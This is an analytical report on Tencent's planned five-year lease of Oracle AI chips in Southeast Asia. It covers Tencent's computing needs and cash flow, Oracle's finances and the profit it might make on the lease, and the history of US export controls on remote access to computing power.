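Tencent needed computing power abroad because it could not get enough advanced chips in China. It needed them above all for training. Money was not the main obstacle. Tencent (2026) reported capital expenditure of 52.8 billion yuan ($7.8 billion) for the second quarter, 176% more than a year earlier. The entire five-year Oracle lease would have cost $7 billion, or 47.7 billion yuan at the exchange rate Tencent used for that quarter.

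### Spending and cash flow

Tencent's free cash flow in the second quarter was minus 13.8 billion yuan. It was the first negative figure in more than a decade, according to the Financial Times report that Dina summarized, and the first since 2005, according to the brokerage Longport. Tencent calculates free cash flow by taking the cash from its operations, which was 52.7 billion yuan, and subtracting what it paid for capital goods (59.3 billion), films, music and other media content (5.0 billion), and existing leases (2.2 billion).

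Tencent counts prepayments for computing power in operating cash flow, not in capital expenditure. Without them, operating cash flow would have been about twice as high. Tencent reported that free cash flow would have been 37.6 billion yuan without the prepayments, so it must have prepaid about 51.4 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in three months. The reported $2.1 billion for Oracle would have been only part of that, so it is probably a coincidence that the quarter's negative free cash flow was about the same size.

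Spending rose again in the third quarter, with capital expenditure reaching 81.4 billion yuan, compared with a forecast of 55.4 billion cited in 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). 智东西 calculated in *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) that prepayments for computing power came to another 86 billion yuan. The table gives amounts in billions of yuan.

| | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
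|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 13.0 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Prepayments for computing power | – | – | 51.4 | 86.0 |
| Free cash flow | 58.5 | 56.7 | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Cash minus debt at quarter's end | 102.4 | 146.9 | 58.2 | −13.7 |

Tencent's third-quarter capital expenditure in 2026 was 527% higher than a year earlier, but the 2025 figure was unusually low, having fallen by 24%, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* attributes the low spending in 2025 to the availability of AI chips, not to a change in strategy. Part of the 2026 increase therefore came from purchases Tencent had been unable to make earlier.

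In half a year Tencent went from a large cash surplus to a small net debt. The technology commentator 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, attributed this mainly to prepayments for computing power, although Tencent also spent 56.3 billion yuan on dividends and share buybacks in the second quarter. Its loans grew from 251 billion yuan at the start of the year to 380 billion at the end of September. Tencent can easily carry that debt, since its shares in other listed companies alone were worth 505 billion yuan.

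On the earnings call of 18 November, chief strategy officer James Mitchell said that Tencent was leaving some prepaid contracts for computing power because of "recent changes", and that he expected some of the prepayments to be returned, 卫夕指北 reported. Mitchell named no supplier in the reported remarks, but they are consistent with the end of the Oracle lease two weeks earlier.

The lease was small compared with Tencent's annual capital expenditure. Tencent reported in November that it had spent 166.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about 248 billion yuan, or $36 billion. Rent of $1.4 billion a year would equal about 4% of that. The share is approximate because the rent covers electricity and repairs as well as chips, while capital expenditure includes land and offices. Mitchell expected quarterly cash spending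 to stay near its peak through 2027.

### Training, running and renting out

Tencent's second-quarter results listed the uses of the prepaid computing power in much the same order as its executives did: improving the Hunyuan models, running them, and meeting outside demand for cloud services.

Tencent's training runs had become more frequent as well as larger. The company rebuilt its training systems in February 2026, then released a preview of Hy3 ("Hy" is short for Hunyuan) in late April, the finished Hy3 in July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the finished Hy4 on 4 November. Hy4 has more parameters than Hy3, so each step of its training takes more computation.

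Tencent's *2026 Second Quarter Results Presentation* (2026) also described plans to expand reinforcement learning, which follows a model's initial training on text. The model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful approaches more likely. This can use a great deal of computing power, even without new text, because every attempt requires running the model, often through many steps.

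Tencent released the finished Hy4 on the day the Financial Times reported the cancellation of the Oracle lease. If few or none of the leased chips were running by then, the lease would mainly have benefited Hy4's successor.

Most of the demand for running models came from WorkBuddy, an agent for office work that Tencent launched in March. By early November, more than 10 million people were using it each day, consuming more than 100 trillion tokens a day, the word fragments that models read and write. That is about 10 million tokens per user per day, far more than anyone could read. An agent uses so many because it rereads files and its own earlier steps each time it acts. Tencent's chips may not process all of them, since WorkBuddy also offers other companies' models, some of which Tencent may buy as a service.

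The agent inside WeChat is called Xiaowei. Tencent wants it to help users find, choose and order products through Mini Programs, the small apps that run within WeChat. In August it was a small-scale prototype that asked users to confirm its actions at several steps. By November it had 30 million daily users, about 2% of WeChat's 1.45 billion monthly users.

Tencent has made Xiaowei cheap to run by using WeLM, a small model customized for WeChat, although Xiaowei could in principle need an enormous number of chips. Management expected that offering Xiaowei to all 1.4 billion users would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, had earlier in the year, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, acknowledged that Xiaowei was weaker than Muse, Meta's agent, and said this was deliberate. He expected it to catch up in about 18 months as computing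 became more efficient.

ChinaTechNews wrote that Tencent wanted the Oracle chips for its next models and its agent tools. Training a better model for agents would fit that description. Tencent is much less likely to have wanted them to serve Xiaowei's users from Southeast Asia, because the agent needs little computing power and handles a lot of private information.

In August, executives presented the third use, renting out chips, mainly as insurance. Lau told analysts that in the worst case Tencent could rent out its infrastructure and recover the cost, according to The Next Web's *Tencent’s AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow*. Mitchell said renting out everything would bring a decent return immediately, but building its own models would earn more in the long run. Management also said it could resell, at a profit of more than 30%, computing power it had prepaid for a few months earlier,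 but did not intend to. Rental prices rose during the spring, so a profit of that size is plausible.

Tencent changed course within a quarter, assigning more computing power to chip rental and to selling access to models it runs for customers. Growth in cloud revenue rose from 21% to 35%. Chip rental revenue grew by more than 30%, over a year according to 智东西 but over a single quarter according to 卫夕指北. The quarterly reading is more likely, because 卫夕指北 gave it alongside quarterly figures for two other parts of the cloud business.

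Tencent had capacity to rent out partly because it had learned to produce many more tokens from the same chips, but it was also warning of delays to its next model. So in November it was short specifically of chips suited to training, whereas in August its cloud business had been short of computing power in general.

### Hunyuan against its Chinese rivals

Tencent began 2026 behind its rivals in AI. In August, The Next Web described it as the only one of China's biggest technology companies without a leading model. The startup Moonshot had matched industry leaders with its Kimi K3 model, using far fewer resources, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max topped several rankings. Tencent invested in DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, and built DeepSeek's V4 model into its own products.

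Hy3 was a mid-sized model, and Tencent claimed only that it was much better than most models of similar size and competitive with some larger ones. It was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process, so a low price can raise a model's rank, as can quality.

Hy4 brought Tencent much closer to the leading developers. On 6 November it ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that compares models' performance as agents on measures including task completion and user satisfaction. Tencent said Hy4 had reached the top level in China. Tencent chose which ranking to cite, and a rival's next release could end its lead. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the description of Tencent three months earlier as a company without a serious model.

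ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, competes with Tencent most visibly in products. In June, WorkBuddy and Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy recorded 27.5 million interactions on personal computers, compared with 12.8 million for ByteDance's coding tool Trae, according to figures Tencent presented. In November, Caixin reported that WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and the office version of ByteDance's Doubao had more than 8 million. These numbers do not measure the quality of the two companies' models, especially since WorkBuddy's users can choose models from other developers.

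Moonshot's success with fewer resources is a reason to doubt that Tencent needed such a large lease to compete, since better methods can make up for some missing chips. But Tencent was trying to release a new major version every two months while moving to larger models, and chips in use for one version are not available for experiments on the next. More computing power would have made that schedule easier to keep.

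### What limited each other source of chips

Buying **Nvidia chips licensed for China** would have let Tencent keep the machines in its own buildings. But deliveries depended on Washington granting licenses and Beijing letting companies buy, and either could change its policy after Tencent had prepared a building. Chips that comply with US export rules were also scarce. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that China's two sources of Nvidia computing power, compliant cards and rentals abroad, were both running short.

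Tencent already relied on Chinese chips to run models. Mitchell said a surprisingly small number of them could serve Hy4 Flash, a version of Hy4 that costs 95% less to use. The chips processed far more tokens than Tencent had thought possible a year earlier, and the company kept buying more of them, according to Yicai Global. Lau was less optimistic about training, where he expected Chinese suppliers to catch up only in the long run.

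Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. US controls stop TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, from making them for Huawei, and keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories. That limits how fast the chips are and how many Huawei can sell. Developers also have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia chips, and a fault that is tolerable on a few machines can repeatedly stop a training run on thousands. DeepSeek was still struggling with Ascend in November, judging by 卫夕指北's wish that its efforts would soon succeed.

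Tencent also backs Enflame, a Chinese designer of AI chips whose shares nearly tripled on their first day of trading in Shanghai in September. The stake gives Tencent a reason to help Enflame adapt its chips to Hunyuan, but Enflame pays other companies to make its chips, so the investment doesn't add factory capacity.

In November 2025, Tencent's management said it had enough chips for internal needs but too few to serve all its potential cloud customers, according to iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*. WorkBuddy launched four months later. The agents and larger models of 2026 used the same chips for purposes that had barely existed when Tencent made its estimate. A chip that serves WorkBuddy's users during the day cannot also be used for a training run that lasts for weeks.

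Yicai Global reported that in late 2025 Tencent was using A100 and H100 chips outside China for its cloud and gaming businesses. Its contracts at Datasection covered less than a sixth as many chips as the Oracle lease. A change in US rules could end the Oracle lease and these earlier rentals all at once.

### Why training moves abroad more easily

Tencent could train a model in Southeast Asia and then run it in China, leaving its chips there free to serve users. Delay, privacy law and the way chips work together are all reasons for this split, though not equally strong ones.

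Network delay is the weakest reason. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. That is negligible in a training run that lasts weeks, and a chatbot user would hardly notice it because the model takes seconds to write an answer. Delay matters more for an agent such as Xiaowei, which may have to consult a shop, a map and a payment service in China one after another. Twenty such exchanges would add half a second under ideal conditions, and several times that on a congested international line.

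Privacy law is a much stronger reason. Under rules China issued in March 2024, a company generally needs to pass a government security assessment before sending the personal information of a million or more people abroad in a year. The threshold is 10,000 people for sensitive information, such as financial account details. Xiaowei already had 30 million daily users in November, and it works inside an app that people use for private messages and payments. Running it abroad would continuously send some of that information out of China.

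Training can largely avoid this problem because much of the data is public text, computer code and exercises that developers have written or generated. Tencent can check this data once, copy it to the foreign data center and use it repeatedly. But Tencent says it also continually feeds experience from its products back into training, and some of that comes from users in China. It would have to remove personal details from this data before sending it abroad, or do that part of the training in China.

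The finished model is easy to bring back. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the 790-gigabyte model from the earlier example in under 11 minutes. Tencent would have to do this only once per version, whereas a service for users needs a constant connection.

Tencent would want a linked cluster abroad large enough for an entire training run, not just part of one, because chips training the same model must regularly combine their corrections to its parameters. If half the chips were in Shenzhen and half in Southeast Asia, and the corrections took up as much space as the parameters, a single exchange over the same connection would again take almost 11 minutes. Ten thousand exchanges would take 73 days, during which the chips would mostly wait. Developers can reduce the traffic by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often, but that makes training harder to manage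 and can make it less effective.

Inference rarely needs such links, so Tencent can add Chinese chips for it in small batches wherever it has space and electricity. For training, chips scattered across many sites are much less useful than the same number in one well-connected cluster.

The Oracle lease would have suited this arrangement reasonably well, even though its chips were spread over several data centers. Tencent could have trained a large model at one site and tested smaller ones at the others. Reinforcement learning is also easier to split across sites than the initial training, because many copies of a model can attempt tasks separately and send back only their results.

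卫夕指北 concluded in November that the new US rule had largely blocked the practice of training models abroad and running them at home. Lau told analysts that restrictions now affected both the computing power Tencent rented and what it built itself, and that the next version of Hunyuan might take longer. Investors had expected Hy5 around the end of the year, based on the two-month schedule.

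## Why Oracle wanted the contract

In 2026 Oracle was short of upfront cash and large customers other than OpenAI, and Tencent offered both. It was spending far more on data centers than its business brought in, and much of its future revenue depended on a few AI companies. But the lease was small for Oracle, and the need for cash explains the prepayment better than it explains the low price.

### How Oracle builds data centers and gets paid

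Oracle's AI business starts with a customer signing a contract to rent computing power for years, and Oracle adds the promised sum to its backlog. Oracle then needs a building with electricity, which it often leases from a data center operator, and buys chips, servers and network equipment to fill the space. Once the machines work, Oracle hands them over and bills the customer monthly, quarterly or annually.

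Oracle runs short of cash because it has to buy the chips before it can collect rent on them. The shortfall widens as Oracle grows, because each new contract needs new hardware before the earlier ones have paid for theirs. Oracle had a backlog of $638 billion at the end of May 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators. It expected only 12% of that, about $77 billion, to become revenue within a year, with 34% in the next two years, 34% in the two years after that, and the rest later.

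Oracle fills the gap by selling bonds and shares. Customers can narrow it by paying for chips in advance or by buying chips themselves and supplying them for Oracle to run. In June, Oracle (2026) put the hardware that customers had prepaid or supplied under its large AI contracts at $75 billion.

Oracle told investors that its data center leases typically do not match its customers' contracts in length or price. If a customer leaves or cannot pay, Oracle still owes rent on the data center and may not find another tenant on acceptable terms.

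### The latest figures

Oracle's fiscal 2027 runs from June 2026 to May 2027. The table uses figures from the annual report and the quarterly results that Oracle (2026) published on 10 September. The quarter's capital expenditure is from AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of the earnings call. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Fiscal 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 67.4 | 19.3 |
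| Cash from operations | 32.0 | 23 |
| Capital expenditure | 55.7 | 28 |
| Free cash flow | −23.7 | −5 |
| Backlog at the end | 638 | 664 |

Without customers' prepayments, the quarter's free cash flow shortfall would have been much larger, at about $15 billion. AlphaSense puts capital expenditure after prepayments at $18 billion, which implies that customers paid about $10 billion in advance. For Tencent, by contrast, prepayments turned free cash flow negative.

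Oracle planned capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, at least as much as the $90 billion it expected in revenue. It planned to use prepayments to keep its own share of the spending to $70 billion or less.

Oracle owed $129.5 billion in notes and other borrowings at the end of May, $37 billion more than a year earlier. Interest cost it $4.6 billion in fiscal 2026, more than a fifth of its operating income.

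### How much depends on OpenAI

Oracle's reported backlog rose from $138 billion in May 2025 to $455 billion three months later. Oracle had signed four contracts with three customers that quarter, according to a company statement quoted in *Strong Cloud and Infrastructure growth, while RPO explodes over 350% for Oracle*. Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* attributed the jump mainly to developers of large language models.

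The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's contract was worth about $300 billion. If its terms have not changed, it made up between 41% and 45% of Oracle's August 2026 backlog. The share would be 45% if Oracle had not yet delivered any of the contract, and 41% if all $25.5 billion of Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue since June 2025 had come from OpenAI, which is certainly an overestimate.

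The rest is spread more widely but still includes several very large customers. In February, Oracle (2026) named AMD, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, TikTok and xAI among the largest customers of its cloud infrastructure. No customer had yet provided 10% of Oracle's annual revenue, so most of its dependence on OpenAI was still to come, but Oracle was already paying for the data centers. It acknowledged in its annual report that some customers might be heavily in debt and that its credit checks could not remove the risk that they would not pay.

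Tencent was a much safer debtor. Its operations brought in about $7.8 billion in the second quarter, so it could have paid Oracle a year's rent from a few weeks' cash.

### What investors thought

Oracle's shares had fallen 29.5% in 2026 before trading began on 1 October. They barely moved that day after news of the Tencent lease, according to Investor's Business Daily figures that Dina relayed. Investors already knew Oracle had plenty of orders. They worried about the cost of delivering them, and another order did little to ease that worry.

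Oracle tried to reassure them at a meeting on 28 October. It forecast that capital expenditure would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Analysts had expected negative free cash flow for fiscal 2029, according to *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社. Oracle (2026) also set a revenue target of at least $225 billion for fiscal 2030. *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026) reported that the shares rose as much as 14% during the day. They closed 10.7% higher. Before the meeting, they had fallen by about 60% since a similar one in October 2025.

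At the same meeting, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion in further outside funding for its AI expansion until the end of fiscal 2030, according to Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). It used the full allowance within days, pricing $10 billion of new shares and $10 billion of notes (a type of bond) on 2 November. The shares sold for $116 each, according to dpa-AFX's *Oracle Prices $20 Bln Stock And Notes Offering At $116/Shr* (2026). That was 11.2% below their last closing price before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). At the closing price, the same shares would have brought in almost $1.3 billion more.

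Selling the notes so soon was a change of plan. In June, Oracle had expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, including this $20 billion, but to issue no more debt before the end of 2026. Oracle's shares fell after it filed its plans. Hess (2026), in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds as concerns grow*, took the fall as a sign that investors were growing wary of debt taken on before the AI revenue arrived.

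The interest rates suggest that lenders had become more cautious too. The table compares the November notes with notes of similar maturity that Oracle had sold in fiscal 2026.

| Year due | Sold in fiscal 2026 | Sold in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4.55% | 7.00% |
| 2031 | 4.95% | 7.45% |
| 2033 | 5.35% | 7.85% |
| 2036 (earlier notes), 2037 (new notes) | 5.70% | 8.00% |
| 2046 | 6.55% | 8.65% |

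The new notes cost Oracle about $240 million a year more than they would have at the earlier rates. Part of the increase may reflect higher interest rates in general rather than doubts about Oracle. The 8.65% Stan mentioned applies only to the $1.5 billion due in 2046, and the average across all the notes is 7.8%.

Both sales were due to close on 4 November, the day the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease. *Caught Between Washington And Beijing* (Prior, 2026) reports that Oracle's shares were down 40% for the year by 9 November. The fundraising and a market-wide sell-off on 5 November came in the same week, so the fall cannot be attributed to the loss of Tencent.

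### What the lease was worth to Oracle

Oracle's capital expenditure was running at more than $2 billion a week, so Tencent's upfront payment of about $2.1 billion would have covered about one week of it. The payment equals 39% of Oracle's cash shortfall in the quarter to August, which Prior puts at $5.396 billion, but that comparison overstates the payment's importance.

The rent, an average of $1.4 billion a year, equals 1.6% of the revenue Oracle expected in fiscal 2027 and almost 5% of its annual cloud infrastructure revenue at that summer's pace. The full $7 billion is about 1% of Oracle's backlog.

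Oracle booked more than $30 billion of new AI contracts between June and August. If the Tencent lease was among them, it made up almost a quarter of the total. If Oracle signed the lease in the previous three months, it made up about 8% of the $85 billion increase in Oracle's backlog over that period.

Oracle's accounts may also include the prepayment. When a customer pays more than a year ahead, accounting rules can require Oracle to treat the money partly as a loan and record interest on it. Oracle received $4.6 billion of such prepayments in fiscal 2026 and none in the two years before. Tencent's money would be nearly half of that if it arrived by the end of May, or part of the next quarter's $10 billion if it arrived in June. Oracle doesn't identify the customers behind either total.

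### Profit at $1.60 an hour

The average price of $1.60 per chip-hour, or $70,000 per chip over five years, would have left Oracle a thin profit on H100s and a loss on newer chips. The estimate below uses the middle of IntuitionLabs' price range for each type of server. It assumes that an H100 or H200 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. It assumes 2.8 kilowatts for a B200, because Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity over the summer with slightly more than 300,000 chips.

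The other costs are assumptions:

- Network and storage add 15% to the price of the servers.
- Space in a building costs $150 per kilowatt a month.
- Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- Staff and repairs cost $1,000 per chip a year.

| Per chip over five years | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, network and storage | $41,000 | $53,000 | $65,000 |
| Building and electricity | $19,000 | $19,000 | $37,000 |
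| Staff and repairs | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost | $65,000 | $77,000 | $107,000 |
| Left from $70,000 of rent | $5,000 | −$7,000 | −$37,000 |

On H100s, Oracle would have kept less than 8% of the rent before interest and taxes. Its operating margin across the whole company, including its very profitable software, was 31% in fiscal 2026. The profit on the H100s would mostly disappear if space cost $200 per kilowatt a month, and would nearly double with a 10% discount on the hardware.

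The prepayment could have decided whether the lease made money. It came to $21,000 per chip, about half the cost of an H100 with its network and storage. If Oracle borrowed the other half at 5% and paid the loan down from each year's rent, it would need more than four years to clear the debt and would make about $2,600 per chip, or $260 million in total. Without the prepayment, it would have to borrow the full cost and would lose about $1,000 per chip.

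Oracle could also have broken even on H200s, excluding interest, if it had bought the hardware for 13% less than IntuitionLabs' prices, which is plausible for a buyer of its size. It could have recovered more money by renting the chips out again after five years. AlphaSense notes that Oracle had renewed or resold chip capacity at prices 20% above the previous contracts, so older chips were holding their value in 2026.

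Neither effect would make the B200 profitable. Oracle would only just break even if the building and electricity were free. Oracle has lost money on Blackwell chips before, but a planned loss of $3.7 billion on a $7 billion contract is hard to believe.

### Whether the need for cash explains the price

Oracle had cheaper ways to raise $2.1 billion than accepting a low rent in return for a large upfront payment. Although it fits the description of a company short of cash in some ways, which might make such terms acceptable, it had other sources of money in the spring of 2026, when the companies probably signed the lease. At the end of May it held $31.9 billion in cash and securities. It had not drawn on a $10 billion credit line or started a program to sell $20 billion of shares. It had also recently sold notes due in 2031 at 4.95%.

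At a borrowing rate of 5%, receiving 30% of the rent upfront is worth about 6 cents per chip-hour to Oracle. A bigger discount for prepayment would have cost Oracle more than issuing bonds. The lease's length and early date better explain the price.

Oracle said that most of the growth in its backlog between December and May came from contracts in which the customer had prepaid for the chips or supplied them, so Tencent's prepayment was not a special favor. The 30% Tencent prepaid would have covered only about half the hardware even if the chips were H100s. Oracle's shortage of cash helps explain why it wanted prepayments from its customers in general.

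Customers' money became more valuable to Oracle in November, when the company reached the $20 billion limit it had promised to keep to in its fundraising. Unless it broke that promise, any further cash for AI data centers would have to come from its operations, suppliers or customers. If Oracle has to return Tencent's full prepayment, the refund will equal about a tenth of the money it had just raised.

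**Filling unused capacity in Asia** is a plausible motive if the capacity was data center space, but not if it was chips. Oracle's chips were in use 97.9% of the time in the summer quarter, according to AlphaSense. At that rate, Oracle would have had 100,000 idle chips only if its fleet numbered almost five million. Oracle may have had data center space in Southeast Asia, leased or planned, that needed a large tenant, but no report establishes this.

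**Spreading customer risk** was a small benefit. Prior wrote that observers had seen the lease as a meaningful step away from dependence on OpenAI, but adding $7 billion to the backlog lowers OpenAI's share by only about half a percentage point. Although Tencent was very likely to pay, the lease added the risk that a government would stop Oracle from serving it. In its annual report, filed on 22 June, Oracle listed export controls that might prevent it from serving customers because of their location, ownership or ties to restricted countries.

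**Winning a large tenant** is the most convincing of the ordinary motives. Tencent had plenty of money but could not buy all the chips it wanted, so a first lease might have led to others. Oracle already supplied another Chinese company, ByteDance, in Malaysia, and knew how much demand there was. It could have accepted a thin profit on the first lease, particularly when Tencent was paying for a good part of the hardware.

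The contract was probably worth less to Oracle when it cancelled than when it signed, because rents had risen. If Oracle could lease out the same chips at the 20% premium it reported for other capacity, a new five-year lease would bring in $8.4 billion. That depends on finding a tenant quickly, which became less certain when a surplus of chips appeared in late November.

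## Why the lease was legal when it was signed

The lease was very probably legal because US rules controlled where an AI chip went and who received it, but not who used it over a network. When Oracle installs chips in its own data center in Malaysia, the recipient is an American company. Tencent would have received only computing power, which BIS had treated as a service since 2009. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that until November 2026 US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would have required a license.

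The chips were still under American jurisdiction, although Taiwanese factories make most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR cover many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or factory equipment. BIS could therefore have required a license to ship a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia. Before November 2026, it did not enforce any such requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand when the buyer was American.

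### Computing power as a service

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to cloud computing, then a new business. BIS replied in an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how it interprets its rules in a particular case (BIS 2009). The EAR cover goods, software and technology. BIS reasoned that a company sends customers none of these when it lets them run calculations on its computers, so the regulations don't cover the service.

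BIS also concluded that if a user sends the results of a calculation abroad, the provider is not the exporter, because the user receives the main benefit. It further concluded that the provider does not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because the service is outside the EAR. Sending the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions could still be an export.

The opinion also contained an exception that became important later. An American company needs a license for any service, even one outside the EAR, if it knows the service will directly assist work on missiles in certain countries or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

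Later opinions followed the same reasoning. In 2011 BIS considered a cloud company whose foreign IT staff could see customers' controlled technical files. Showing such files to a foreign national can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even inside the United States. BIS replied that the cloud company was not an exporter and so could not be a deemed exporter. Export Law Blog objected that a company can be a deemed exporter without being an exporter. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to software that foreigners use on an American server without downloading it. The user sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. DeButts (2014) counted this as the third opinion in the series.

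These letters gave Oracle good but incomplete protection. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, and the Tencent lease did differ. The company that wrote in 2008 described loosely connected computers shared by many users, and said it could not see what they were running. Tencent would probably have had whole clusters to itself for years. That difference matters for a 2009 answer in which BIS waived some access restrictions because nobody could tell which machine a user was on. It does not affect the main argument, since Oracle would not have shipped Tencent anything whether the computers were shared or dedicated.

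### From the first chip controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022, BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips, requiring a license to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. BIS argued that AI models trained on such chips could help design weapons and improve surveillance. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aim more broadly, as strangling China's AI industry. The reasoning was that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" always lets the armed forces draw on the best commercial AI, so controls on military buyers alone would not work.

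The 2022 controls did not affect renting. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company already under US trade restrictions, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Nvidia also designed the A800 and H800 for China, whose slower chip-to-chip links kept both models within the limits.

In October 2023 BIS tightened the controls. It dropped the test based on links between chips and relied mainly on TPP, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. According to the Federal Register text, it also began to require a license to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS would deny these applications by default.

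This made it about as hard for Tencent to own advanced chips in Singapore as in Shenzhen, so renting from an American company became the obvious alternative.

One passage in the 2023 rule could have applied to Oracle's lease. The foreign direct product rule applies when a Chinese-owned company is a party to a transaction involving the chip, and the examples of parties include the "end-user" as well as the buyer. In ordinary language, a tenant that trains models on a chip for five years is its end user. But BIS evidently did not think the rule covered cloud customers, because it asked the public how to deal with them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, responded.

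CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* advised against restricting American cloud sales to Chinese companies. It argued that the new ownership test already covered the greater danger, Chinese cloud companies' own data centers abroad, and that few Chinese companies were likely to need American clouds while the gap in computing power was small. It also argued that a restriction would push customers to other suppliers and speed up China's chip industry, and that Washington would lose its view of Chinese AI development. If BIS went ahead anyway, CSET thought the agency would have to restrict what American companies and citizens do, because its existing powers over goods would not be enough.

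The trade group SIIA (2024) told BIS that cloud companies generally cannot see what models their customers are developing, so a rule that depended on such knowledge would not work. In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities, mainly to address cyberattacks, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes. The proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary prohibit or set conditions on service to particular customers or countries, but it did not ban renting to Chinese companies in general.

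The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to restricting such a lease. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted places. Under one exception, summarized on JD Supra, certain buyers in 18 places had to promise not to pass the chips on to anyone elsewhere, including through cloud access. None of the 18 was in Southeast Asia. For shipments above a total of 253 million TPP, equal to about 16,000 H100s, BIS wanted to see the promise before the chips shipped. An order the size of Tencent's would have been more than six times that threshold.

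Exporters were due to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but they never had to. That month the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it, as Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* reported.

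But BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that until then it was unclear which parts still applied. When Oracle and Tencent signed, the regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement, and companies were relying on BIS's promise not to enforce it. The promise was public and BIS had kept it for about a year, so the risk of prosecution was small, but a promise was a weaker basis for a five-year contract than a repeal.

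### The May 2025 guidance on training

BIS replaced the abandoned rule with a much narrower warning. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dated 13 May, is two pages long and updates the earlier advisory opinions. It concerns AI models that will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and lists three activities that may need a license when someone knows of such a use:

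- sending chips to a cloud company that will use them to train models for a company with headquarters in China or another embargoed country
- transferring chips a cloud company already has, including by a change in who uses them or what for
- any support or service by an American person or company that may assist such training

The last two items weakened the protection Oracle had from the 2009 opinion. If a change of user can be a transfer, reserving a cluster for Tencent might count as one, even though the chips do not move. The item on American companies applies directly to services, so Oracle could not avoid it by arguing that computing power is a service. BIS had made a similar exception for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons in 2009, and the new statement extended the warning to the training of AI models.

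Ordinary commercial training remained legal. In January 2026, Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, complained that there had been no clear or consistent safeguards against remote access since the Diffusion Rule ended (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

### What Tencent could buy after January 2026

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case reviews for sales to China, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, and it often limits how fast the chip can run a large model. The table gives approximate values calculated from the manufacturers' specifications.

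| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because the two differ mainly in memory. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit. The B200 is far above both limits, so BIS kept its presumption of denial for B200 license applications.

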